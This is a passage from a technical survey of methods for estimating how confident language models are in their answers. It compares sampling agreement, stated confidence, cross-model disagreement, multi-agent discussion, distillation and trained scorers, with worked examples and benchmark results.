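Counting the supporting responses would give the same ranking, though the two dates' scores are closer together than one would expect from their counts of 3 and 2. In a larger graph, the two methods can rank claims differently because a claim also scores higher when it appears in responses that make other well-supported claims. This is desirable only if responses that are right about one thing tend to be right about others.

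Farquhar and colleagues instead ask the model about each claim directly:

1. A language model splits the passage into claims.
2. It writes six questions to which each claim could be the answer, such as "When did construction of Canberra begin?"
3. The target model answers each question three times.
4. The semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim gives one score per question.
5. The average over the six questions is the score of the claim.

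Every answer now addresses the same fact, so it no longer matters if some passages leave a fact out. The method was tested on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. It detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. It requires a lot of sampling, with 18 new answers per claim and 2,700 in all. The paper identifies writing suitable questions as the main source of error.

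The score also doesn't show whether the original claim is in the majority. If the passage has 1923 and all three new answers are 1913, the split is 3–1 and the entropy is 0.56. If two new answers are 1923 and one is 1913, the split and entropy are the same. The share of new answers that agree with the claim would separate the two cases, since it is 0 in the first and 2/3 in the second. Entropy and this share correspond to U(x) and C(x, y), applied to single claims.

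The largest recent test on long text compares only final answers. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses to science and math questions from up to 20 models. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on a dataset of simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. They drew ten responses per prompt and used a follow-up prompt to extract each response's conclusion. The confidence score was the share of responses that reached the same conclusion. This score matched observed accuracy well, while those from the other three methods they tested (stated confidence, P(True) and a method based on token probabilities) did not.

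The result suggests that the simple share of agreeing answers remains useful when the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens. But this share measures agreement only on the conclusion, so two responses that reach the same number through different mistakes count as agreeing. The benchmark excluded methods that score individual claims.

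## Confidence that the model states in words

A stated confidence can come from a single query, whereas agreement measures need several answers to each question. It can also be low when the model repeats the same answer every time, a case in which agreement measures show no uncertainty.

### Asking for a number

Wang and Zhang describe three ways to ask for a number. The replies in the table are invented.

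| Format | Possible reply about Australia's capital |
|---|---|
| One probability after the answer | Canberra, 80% |
| Top K candidates with probabilities (here K = 2) | Canberra, 70%; Sydney, 25% |
| Full distribution that must sum to 1 | Canberra, 62%; Sydney, 23%; Melbourne, 5%; none of the above, 10% |

The second and third formats encourage the model to compare alternative answers before it gives a number. In the third, the model can use "none of the above" to express doubt without giving more weight to a particular alternative. All three formats produce a confidence score C(x, y) between 0 and 1, so ECE and the Brier score can be computed without rescaling.

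The model can state its confidence before or after it reasons about the question. *CALIBER* (2026) treats these as different quantities. Confidence stated before reasoning estimates whether the model can solve the question, so it depends only on x, while confidence stated afterward estimates whether a particular answer is correct.

The scale matters too. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a decimal with two places (101 possible values), a digit from 0 to 9 (10 values), and the words "low", "medium" and "high" (3 values). A finer scale helps only if the model uses the extra values. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with six ordinary chat models. On one test, 91% of the chat models'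 confidence values were multiples of 5%, versus 61% for the reasoning models.

In an extreme case, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 out of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test (Kumaran, 2026, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*). Because nearly all the answers have the same score, the score can hardly do better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

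### Turning hedges into numbers

A model can also express doubt without a number, for example with "I am not very sure". To compare such answers, the scorer has to give each phrase a value, such as 0.3. Wang and Zhang list three sources for these values:

- people's judgments of how confident a phrase sounds,
- a small set of answers whose correctness is known,
- a language model that interprets the phrase in context.

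People's judgments capture how readers understand a phrase, which may differ from how often a model is right when using it. Suppose a table assigns 0.6 to "I think". A model that writes "I think" before most of its answers and is right 90% of the time gets the same score as one that writes it only when guessing and is right 30% of the time.

Values based on known answers avoid this problem, but they fit only the model that gave those answers. If a language model interprets the phrases, the score depends on an auxiliary model. A method may also have no rule for an unexpected phrase. Michael and colleagues excluded 54 replies, such as "maybe", for this reason. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, hedging phrases did worse on average than any of the three numerical formats.

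### The same number from different models

Asking a model to state its confidence is a model-agnostic method, because anyone can send the same request to any model and read the number in the reply. But 80% from one model may not mean the same as 80% from another, since each model's training shaped how it talks about confidence. Michael and colleagues suggest, for example, that training on human ratings may raise a model's stated confidence if the raters prefer confident answers.

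Fine-tuning can make a model's stated confidence better calibrated. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model, for this purpose. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on the kind of questions used in training, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other kinds.

The wording of the request also affects the stated confidence. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to count objects and state its confidence. With a neutral prompt, only about half of the answers given 100% confidence were right. When they added a sentence telling the model to be very cautious and give most answers low confidence, about 90% of the answers that still got 100% were right.

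Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, train a classifier to predict whether a particular model's answer is correct. Its inputs are existing scores, which can include stated confidence, and whether the model was right on the most similar questions in a labeled set. The classifier consistently did better than the scores alone. Like APRICOT, it can work with text-only access but isn't model-agnostic.

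### Adding agreement: BSDetector and SteerConf

Several methods combine stated confidence with agreement among answers. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, introduced BSDetector, which uses a weighted sum. They avoid a scale of 0 to 100 because models nearly always chose numbers above 90. The method has five steps:

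1. Get an answer y at temperature 0.
2. Ask the question five more times at temperature 1, with an instruction to reason step by step.
3. Compare each new answer with y. The similarity is 0.8 times the probability that the two do not contradict each other, according to an entailment model, plus 0.2 if they are identical. The average is O.
4. Ask the model whether y is correct, with the options "correct", "incorrect" and "I am not sure". Then ask whether it is really sure, with the same options. Score the replies 1, 0 and 0.5. The average is S.
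5. Compute C(x, y) = 0.7 O + 0.3 S.

Suppose y is "Canberra", three of the five new answers match it, and two contradict it. Then O = 0.6. If the model first replies "correct" and then "I am not sure", S = 0.75, and the confidence is 0.42 + 0.225 = 0.645.

| AUROC with GPT-3.5 Turbo | Self-assessment alone (S) | Plain repeated sampling | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
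| CSQA (commonsense questions) | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

These results don't show how much the self-assessment improves on agreement alone, because plain sampling also lacked the step-by-step instruction. Removing that instruction from BSDetector reduced its AUROC on GSM8K to 0.84.

SteerConf, the method of Zhou and colleagues, tests how stable a stated confidence is under pressure. It asks the question with five prompts, from "very cautious" through neutral to "very confident", and collects an answer and a confidence each time. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five confidences, and κ is the share of the most common answer, the score is

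$$C = \mu \cdot \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}.$$

Suppose the confidences are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. Three of the answers are Canberra and two are Sydney. Then μ = 0.75, σ = 0.26 and κ = 0.6. The last factor is 0.74, and the score is 0.33.

The score cannot exceed the average stated confidence, since the other two factors are at most 1. This helps with overconfident models. For GPT-3.5, average ECE over seven datasets fell from 0.42 to 0.21. Lowering the score can make calibration worse when a model is already well calibrated. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's ECE on business ethics questions rose from 0.06 to 0.09.

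SteerConf chooses its answer by locating the final score within the range of the five stated confidences and returning the answer from the corresponding prompt, which in the example is the neutral prompt. If the neutral prompt had produced "Sydney", SteerConf would return Sydney with a confidence based on Canberra's share of 3/5. The rule divides by zero when all five confidences are equal, so an implementation has to handle that case separately.

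### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, attribute much overconfidence to suggestibility, in which a model that knows little about a claim may accept it because it appears in the prompt. For example, a model that knows nothing about a person might state 60% confidence that the person was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confidence that the person was born in 1990.

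Their method, DiNCo (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), corrects for this by comparing an answer with its rivals:

1. Get an answer y and have the model list alternatives to it.
2. Ask for the model's confidence c in each one, in separate prompts.
3. Divide the confidence in y by the total, unless the total is below 1:

$$C_{\text{norm}}(x, y) = \frac{c(y)}{\max\big(1,\; c(y) + \sum_{y'} w(y')\,c(y')\big)}.$$

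4. Average the result with the share of sampled answers that agree with y.

Suppose the model gives 0.9 to Canberra and 0.8 to Sydney, and the two answers exclude each other, so w = 1. Canberra's normalized confidence is 0.9/1.7 = 0.53. If three of five sampled answers are Canberra and two are Sydney, the final score is (0.53 + 0.60)/2 = 0.56 for Canberra and (0.47 + 0.40)/2 = 0.44 for Sydney.

Because the denominator is at least 1, the method cannot raise a low confidence. If the model gave 0.3 to Canberra and 0.2 to Sydney, perhaps because it had little confidence in either, Canberra would stay at 0.3 instead of rising to 0.6.

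The weights w come from an entailment model and prevent rivals with the same meaning from being counted twice. If the rivals were "Sydney" and "the city of Sydney", each with a confidence of 0.8, the unweighted total would be 2.5 and Canberra would fall to 0.36. Because the two rivals entail each other, each gets a weight of 1/2, and Canberra stays at 0.53. A rival that does not contradict y gets a weight near 0.

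The separate prompts in step 2 are essential because if a single prompt lists all the candidates, the model can make its numbers add up to 1, which hides the inconsistency that DiNCo is meant to detect. Wang and Zhang simplified this step in their benchmark, using a prompt like the top-K format to get five candidates at once. Their results for DiNCo therefore may not apply to the original method.

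Wang and Stengel-Eskin use the term "verbalized confidence" for both stated numbers and P(True). Most of their experiments use P(True) with token probabilities, but they also tested a text-only version with stated numbers on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions.

| Measure on SimpleQA | GPT-4.1: ECE | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
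| Agreement alone | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| DiNCo, text only | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| DiNCo with token probabilities | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The text-only version is better calibrated than agreement alone but worse at ranking answers. On these questions, agreement alone would work better for someone who only wants to pick out the most doubtful answers.

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) samples answers from the model, groups them by meaning and presents the groups to the model as options in a multiple-choice question. For the capital of Australia, the options would be (A) Canberra, (B) Sydney and (C) none of the above. The confidence in Canberra is the token probability of "A", so the method needs more than the model's text. Someone without access to that probability could ask the multiple-choice question repeatedly and count how often the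 model picks "A", which would take more queries.

With eight extra samples per question, the method reached an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.94 on TriviaQA for all seven open models tested. Both of its main components contributed. For Qwen2.5-32B, AUROC was 0.94 with the full method and 0.89 when the model judged a single answer without alternatives. It was 0.87 when every sampled answer became a separate option, which makes different wordings of the same answer compete for probability.

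### Whether reasoning models state confidence better

Michael and colleagues found a large difference between reasoning and chat models on LifeEval, a test they designed. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, predicts their age at death, and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from US life tables.

| LifeEval averages | Reasoning models | Chat models |
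|---|---|---|
| True probability of being within range | 54% | 53% |
| Stated confidence | 54% | 67% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The predictions were about equally good, so the difference in calibration comes from the confidence the models stated. Age and size may explain some of it, since the chat group included older and smaller models such as Claude Haiku 3. But the gap also appears between two DeepSeek models, with an ECE of 0.031 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 0.124 for DeepSeek-V3.

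LifeEval suits reasoning models because they can calculate the probability from rough figures for how long people live. Their advantage is less clear when they must estimate whether a recalled fact is correct. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found little difference between reasoning and other models on short factual questions, possibly because these require little reasoning. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found that reasoning models were still overconfident on factual questions.

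Training a model to answer correctly doesn't by itself produce good confidence statements, according to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026). On programming tasks, the stated numbers clustered at the same few values for right and wrong answers, even after training aimed at calibration. The hosted models in the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Kumaran are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so newer models may behave differently.

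### Style or knowledge

A common objection is that stated confidence reflects a way of speaking. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from text how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they express it. The results of SteerConf's prompts fit this view, since an instruction about tone changed the model's stated confidence without giving it new information about the question.

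The same experiment also provides evidence against the objection, because AUROC rose by 29%. Shifting every number down by the same rule would have left AUROC unchanged, so the model must have lowered its confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones.

Kumaran asked models to answer a question and then rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC that was 0.16 higher on average over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format. For token probabilities, the two AUROCs did not differ reliably.

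That gap alone does not show that the confidence is uninformative. Suppose a model states 0.9 for half its answers and 0.6 for the rest, each group is correct at exactly the stated rate, and the model gives the user only the answers rated 0.9. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the AUROC is 1 for predicting which answers it gives and only 0.70 for predicting which are correct, a gap of 0.30.

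Kumaran recognized this problem and ran a further test on four models without reasoning, removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. Stated confidence therefore seems to contain a component that reflects the model's readiness to stand by an answer. This component predicts behavior, so it is more than style, but it adds little information about whether the answer is correct. The test uses token probabilities to measure the evidence for an answer, and Kumaran considers them much less suitable for this purpose in reasoning models.

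Studies of models' internal states suggest that models have more information about their errors than their stated confidence conveys. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found that a linear predictor reading a reasoning model's internal state was well calibrated on questions where the model's stated confidence was too high. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that after calibration training, a model gave low confidence for most of its wrong answers. It concludes that the model already had this signal and that training helped it put the signal into words. So the objection applies to many models as released, but training can make their stated confidence more reliable.

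The objection also does not show that users would be better off with token probabilities. Kumaran could compare stated confidence with token probabilities in seven combinations of reasoning model and dataset, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four.

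## What one model's samples cannot show, and what a second model adds

The level of agreement among a model's answers can mislead in two ways. A model asked five times for the capital of Australia might answer "Sydney" every time. The semantic entropy would be 0, the lowest possible value, even though every answer was wrong. If the same model were asked five times to name one component of the fire triangle (the three things a fire needs), it might answer heat twice, fuel twice and oxygen once. All five answers would be right, but the semantic entropy would be 1.05.

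Drawing more answers wouldn't help. In both cases the score correctly measures how much the model's answers vary, but it doesn't measure whether they are true.

### What agreement implies when one answer is right

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, work out what a model's distribution of answers p can reveal about its errors. They compare p with a true distribution p*, which assigns a probability to each correct answer:

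$$\underbrace{CE(p^*, p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{KL(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

CE is the cross-entropy. The aleatoric term is 0 when only one answer is right. The epistemic term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. In the standard decomposition, "epistemic" instead means disagreement between versions of a model.

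With a single right answer y*, the divergence is −log p(y*), which must be large when entropy is high. If a model splits its answers 0.6 to 0.4, no answer has a probability above 0.6, so the divergence is at least −log 0.6 = 0.51 whichever answer is right.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on the model's average divergence L over all questions:

$$P\big(p(y^*) \ge \gamma \;\big|\; H(p) \le \delta\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{L}{-\log(1-\gamma)\,P(H(p) \le \delta)}.$$

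Here γ is the smallest probability the top answer can have when the entropy is at most δ. For δ = 0.20, γ is 0.95. Suppose 80% of questions have an entropy this low and L = 0.5. Then the model gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.95 on at least 79% of those questions. The other 21% could all be confident errors like "Sydney". The guarantee therefore applies to a collection of questions, not to any particular one, and it weakens as the model becomes less accurate.

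If a question may have several right answers, neither guarantee holds. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of p can then separate a good distribution from a bad one. For any p, the true distribution might equal p, in which case the divergence is 0, or the only right answer might be the one to which p assigns the lowest probability. With K possible answers, that probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence in the second case is at least log K.

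### Questions with several right answers

To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues estimated p* from English Wikipedia. They counted how often it connects a question's keywords with each accepted answer, and used an entailment model to check that the passages state the fact. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They added such probabilities to two existing question sets to create MAQA\* (468 questions) and AmbigQA\* (2,553 questions).

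They tested three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each with and without instruction tuning. The table shows how often a score ranked two questions correctly by divergence, where 0.5 is chance. Each range covers the six model versions.

| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | AmbigQA\* | MAQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

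On the most ambiguous questions, many uncertainty scores tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Adding other models did not help. For example, if three models each always name a different component of the fire triangle, they disagree as much as possible even though all three are right.

These results measure how closely distributions match, not whether answers are correct. A model that always answers "oxygen" is always right, but its divergence from the Wikipedia frequencies is about 2.2, using the probability of 0.01 that Tomov and colleagues give missing answers. The instruction-tuned models often behaved like this, giving a single answer to most questions even when several were valid. The estimate of p, like Herbold and Lemmerich's, counts each answer's probability twice, which makes distributions look too concentrated.

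Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoid the first problem by accepting any valid answer as correct. They built 539 triplets of questions on matching topics, with people checking each one:

- A question with one right answer.
- A question with several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- A question without an essential detail, such as "When was that building constructed?" Here the only correct response is to ask for clarification or decline to answer.

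Three open models answered the questions, and GPT-5 judged the answers. The researchers then rejected up to 75% of the answers, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how much the accuracy of the rest improved.

| Questions | Measures that did well |
|---|---|
| One right answer | agreement combined with token probabilities |
| Several right answers | token probabilities, which could beat agreement and combinations |
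| One right answer, mixed with missing details | stated confidence, especially for the larger models |
| All three kinds | agreement alone, often the best |

No measure was best throughout. When a question was missing a detail, the models nearly always picked an interpretation and answered, so nearly all those answers counted as wrong. A measure could therefore do well just by separating vague questions from clear ones. A model's stated confidence can reflect a question's vagueness even if all its sampled answers assume the same building.

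For users with text-only access, questions with several right answers are the hardest case, because the measures that did best on them need token probabilities. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) collects a model's answers under different clarifications of the question and treats disagreement between them as a sign of ambiguity, much as Spectral Uncertainty does. Clarification helps only when the question is missing details, and some questions, such as "Name one component of the fire triangle", are already clear but have several right answers, in this case three.

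### Are these measures only clustering?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that the field has made a category error. Their argument has three steps:

1. The main uncertainty measures are forms of clustering. Semantic entropy sorts answers into groups, graph measures estimate the number of groups, and P(True) divides the model's internal states into regions of high and low confidence.
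2. Clustering without labeled examples can show that some points lie close together, but it can't show whether they correspond to anything real.
3. The measures therefore capture only internal consistency, and they are blind to answers that are consistently wrong.

In slides for the paper, Chen and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that answers "Sydney" all three times it is asked for Australia's capital, and a user who trusts it because it is consistent.

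The first step is right about semantic entropy and the graph measures. For P(True), the evidence is a plot in which high-scoring internal states lie apart from low-scoring ones. Any classifier that depends on those states could produce such a plot, including one trained on labeled answers, which is the kind of method the paper recommends.

Chen and colleagues also compared which questions different measures rate as most uncertain, using Qwen2.5-32B on QASC, a set of science questions. The overlap between the top 10% by semantic entropy and the top 10% by P(True) was 0.08, calculated as shared questions divided by all questions on either list. Two random lists would have an overlap of about 0.05. The overlap between semantic entropy and the eigenvalue sum was 0.13. These figures support the complaint that results depend heavily on the choice of measure, but they are harder to reconcile with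 the paper's claim that the measures are philosophically identical, since measures of the same thing should select many of the same questions.

The third step holds for a single question, because nothing computed from five copies of "Sydney" can reveal the error, but it is too strong as a claim about many questions. A score can correlate with correctness even if it was computed without labels, and the theorems of Tomov and colleagues state conditions under which it must. Defenders can therefore accept that semantic entropy is clustering and still use it. For instance, Lin and colleagues raised LLaMA's accuracy considerably by keeping only the answers with the best agreement.

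Chen and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that good averages come mostly from easy questions, while the most dangerous errors are the ones that look certain. This is a good reason not to rely on agreement alone in medicine or law. But if one confident error disqualifies a measure, it also disqualifies every imperfect supervised method.

Another defense is that an uncertainty score should measure what the model believes, even when the belief is false. Chen and colleagues respond that researchers already evaluate these scores against correct answers, so the scores have to track the truth. That seems fair for anyone who uses a score to decide whether to trust an answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher studying the model itself may still want to measure its beliefs.

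The proposed test would not solve the problem. It sets a threshold at which fewer than 0.1% of correct answers trigger a false alarm, then counts how many errors an uncertainty measure catches. At such a strict threshold, the measure flags only the answers it rates most uncertain, so it could score well while missing every confident error. A better test would count the false alarms needed to catch nearly all the errors.

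Chen and colleagues place three kinds of method outside their clustering framework: computing entropy or perplexity directly from token probabilities, training on labeled answers, and comparing several models. Like clustering, comparing models measures distances between texts without supervision, but it has the advantage that another model may not make the same mistake.

### Repeated runs and different models

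Ali (2026), in *Stochastic Sampling is Epistemically Shallow*, compared 100 runs of one model at temperature 1 with single runs of 24 different models at temperature 0, on the same questions. Ali looked for groups of questions whose results changed together from run to run or from model to model, and counted one pattern for each eigenvalue too large for random noise to explain. Runs of a single model showed at most one pattern, for all five model families and three benchmarks. The 24 models showed four. In 500 simulations with the same question difficulty but no relationship between questions, there was never more than one pattern.

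The finding for single models follows almost directly from how sampling works. If each question goes to the model in a separate request, the random choices made for one question can't affect another, so if the answers to both change together, that is a coincidence. But different models have lasting differences. One might know more chemistry and another more history, which would make their results differ on whole groups of questions.

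Ali concludes that only a diverse set of models reveals the gaps in a model's knowledge. The abstract also reports that repeated runs give accurate uncertainty estimates for individual questions, which a user needs when scoring one answer. The four patterns show that other models contain additional information, but measuring how much that information improves error detection requires a separate test.

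The table lists four ways to add information that repeated answers to one prompt lack.

| Remedy | Can the same method score a new target model? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with other models' answers | yes, but the score depends on which models are compared | access to several models |
| Let copies of the target discuss varied questions | yes | several rounds of queries |
| Train a small imitation of the target | no, each target needs its own | many target answers and a training run |
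| Train a scorer on graded answers | yes, with some loss of accuracy | graded answers and a training run, then one pass per answer |

### Comparing with other models' answers

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, a study from MIT and other institutions, use only text. They draw n answers r from the target and n from each of m other models. If s is the similarity of two answers, then

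$$U_{\text{self}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r_j), \qquad U_{\text{total}} = 1 - \frac{1}{mn^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k,j} s\big(r_k, r_j^{(i)}\big).$$

U_self is the degree measure of Lin and colleagues, and the paper's epistemic term is the difference U_total − U_self. Adding U_self to the epistemic term cancels U_self and leaves U_total, the average dissimilarity between the target's answers and the other models' answers.

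The table shows some invented cases, with similarities of 1 and 0.

| Target's five answers | Every other model's answers | Self | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all Sydney | all Canberra | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| all Canberra | all Sydney | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| all Sydney | all Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| three Canberra, two Sydney | all Canberra | 0.48 | −0.08 | 0.40 |

The total is high for the confident error in the top row, but it is just as high when the target is right and every other model is wrong, so a strong model will look unreliable on questions that only it answers correctly. The bottom row shows that the epistemic term can be negative, which makes it hard to interpret as an amount of uncertainty.

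Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Each score used ten answers, two from each of the five models for the total and all ten from the target for U_self. The total had a higher average AUROC on every task, with gains of 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on CoQA. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

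The extra information was most useful when the target's answers were most consistent. Among the 5% of questions where they agreed most, the epistemic term was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Some earlier methods would miss these errors because they consult a second model only when the target's answers disagree.

The method worked best on tasks where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly. Across tasks, the AUROC of the epistemic term correlated with this overlap at 0.72. The models' answers match when they are all correct and usually differ when they are guesses. On summarization, where many texts are acceptable, the term was much less informative.

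Gains were also small on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to multiple valid or differently worded answers. Shared errors could be another reason, since a misconception common on the web is likely to appear in every model's training data.

Adding more models protects against shared errors only if their errors are independent. Suppose each added model has a 30% chance of repeating the target model's mistake. If those chances are independent, four added models will all repeat it about 0.8% of the time. If all four learned from the same misleading source, they will all repeat it 30% of the time, and adding a fifth model that learned from that source will not reduce the figure.

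The number of models can also overstate the number of different views. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) recorded which of sixteen models dissented most in each of 450 runs, on questions without a single correct answer. If the models were interchangeable, each would have dissented most in about 6% of runs, but four never did.

### Letting copies of one model discuss

Multi-agent methods create several agents, which are separate conversations with a language model, and use their interactions as evidence. The agents may all run on the same model. *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (2024) introduced DiverseAgentEntropy, which combines varied questions with discussion. Together with the description by Wang and Zhang, the procedure is:

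1. Write several questions that require the same knowledge as the original. For Australia's capital, one might be "In which city does the Australian parliament sit?"
2. Give each question to a separate agent, whose answer becomes its background for the original question.
3. Pair agents that disagree, show them each other's answers and let them revise their own.
4. Use the number of revisions as a sign of how uncertain an agent is.
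5. Compute the entropy of the resulting distribution of answers.

If the model associates the parliament with Canberra but the word "capital" with Sydney, asking the varied questions will reveal a conflict that repeating the original question would miss. Five agents that each answer once and then take part in three rounds would need about 20 queries.

The paper also gives a theoretical argument that discussion recovers the model's true uncertainty. The argument assumes that the agents depend only weakly on one another and that the model has the knowledge to answer the original question. It therefore doesn't cover questions where the model lacks that knowledge, which are the ones a user most needs to identify.

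Because the agents share one set of weights, an error that persists through every rewording will persist through the discussion too. Wang and Zhang warn that the extra queries may bring no improvement when agents share biases or when discussion only strengthens the majority. Other methods give the agents different roles, which changes the prompt but adds no knowledge the model lacked. Collaborative Calibration, for example, assigns them different skills and prompts each for an answer and a confidence.

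### Imitating the target with a small model

A user who can't see a model's token probabilities can train a smaller open model to imitate its answers, then use the smaller model's probabilities instead. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does this with adversarial training, in which a second network typically learns to tell the two models' answers apart while the smaller model learns to make its answers harder to distinguish. The table compares the smaller model before and after this training on TruthfulQA.

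| Target model | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.780 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.723 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4 | 0.778 | 0.808 |

The small model reached most of its performance before it had learned anything about its target, so much of the value may come from having another model assess the answer, and only a little from imitating the target.

The better a copy imitates the target, the more of the target's confident errors it reproduces. If the target gives the wrong answer "Sydney" a probability of 0.99, even a perfect copy does too. The copy also goes out of date when the provider changes the model but keeps its name.

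### Training one scorer on many models

A supervised scorer learns from answers that someone has graded as right or wrong, so it can learn to flag errors that a model makes consistently. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained one to work across target models. It takes a question, an answer and, optionally, the names of the model and the benchmark. From its internal scores z for two possible output tokens, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect", it computes

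$$C(x, y) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{correct}}}}{e^{z_{\text{correct}}} + e^{z_{\text{incorrect}}}}.$$

The main version is a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, and a version one tenth that size performed about as well. The training data were 32,419 graded answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, on 20 benchmarks of text and image questions. Scoring an answer takes a single pass and no further queries to the target model.

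On new questions answered by the seven models whose answers it was trained on, Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.862. On answers from thirteen models absent from its training, its average AUROC was 0.814, with 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra. Performance on unseen models depended heavily on the variety of the training answers. When Pinocchio was trained on answers from only the four strongest models, its average AUROC on eleven unseen models was 0.649. Adding answers from three weaker models to the training data raised it to 0.814.

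The best baseline that needed only one query, a combination of stated confidence and answer length, had an AUROC of 0.649. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Pinocchio's input also included the name of the benchmark each question came from. The target models' accuracy ranged from 17% on Humanity's Last Exam to 88% on MMMU, a test with images. Going by the accuracies in the paper, a rule that used only the benchmark's average accuracy would have had an AUROC of about 0.75. Without the names of the benchmark and the model, Pinocchio's AUROC fell to 0.813. This figure is more relevant to real users, whose questions don't come with a benchmark name.

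Pinocchio does more than recognize difficult questions. Hayes and colleagues selected 397 questions that some of the seven models had answered correctly and others incorrectly. When they compared only answers to the same question, the AUROC was 0.73. Adding or removing phrases such as "I think" changed the overall AUROC by less than 0.02, so the scorer does not depend much on hedging.

The paper also reports that semantic entropy was close to chance on these benchmarks. In the main comparison, the samples came from a stand-in model instead of the target models, which puts any agreement measure at a disadvantage. But the result was similar when Hayes and colleagues sampled directly from LLaMA-3.1-8B on difficult questions, and the same code worked as expected on easy ones.

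AUROC varied by benchmark, from 0.96 on LiveBench to 0.65 on GPQA and 0.56 on the image questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The scorer reads at most 800 characters of an answer, or roughly 130 words, so it can miss errors in longer answers.

Error detectors that read text seem to transfer between models much better than those that read internal states. *CHORD* (2026) trained three kinds of error detector on the internal states of one 8-billion-parameter model and applied them to two others. They did well on the original model but fell close to chance on the other two. A scorer that reads text can avoid this problem because every target model's answers are in the same language.

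An outside model that reads the target's text may detect errors as well as a detector with access to the target's internal states. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) found this when the task was to locate where an error begins in text written by SmolLM2, a small model. The outside models in that comparison were more capable than SmolLM2, so their advantage could come from greater knowledge.

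Shared errors can mislead a trained scorer too. Pinocchio starts from an existing language model, Qwen3-VL, which may have learned the same misconceptions as the target. Training on graded examples can correct these misconceptions, but probably only on topics similar to those in the training data. The grades can also be wrong. GPT-5-mini produced the grades for five of the benchmarks, and if it shares a misconception with the target, the scorer learns to treat the wrong answer as correct.

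## When a score can be read as a probability

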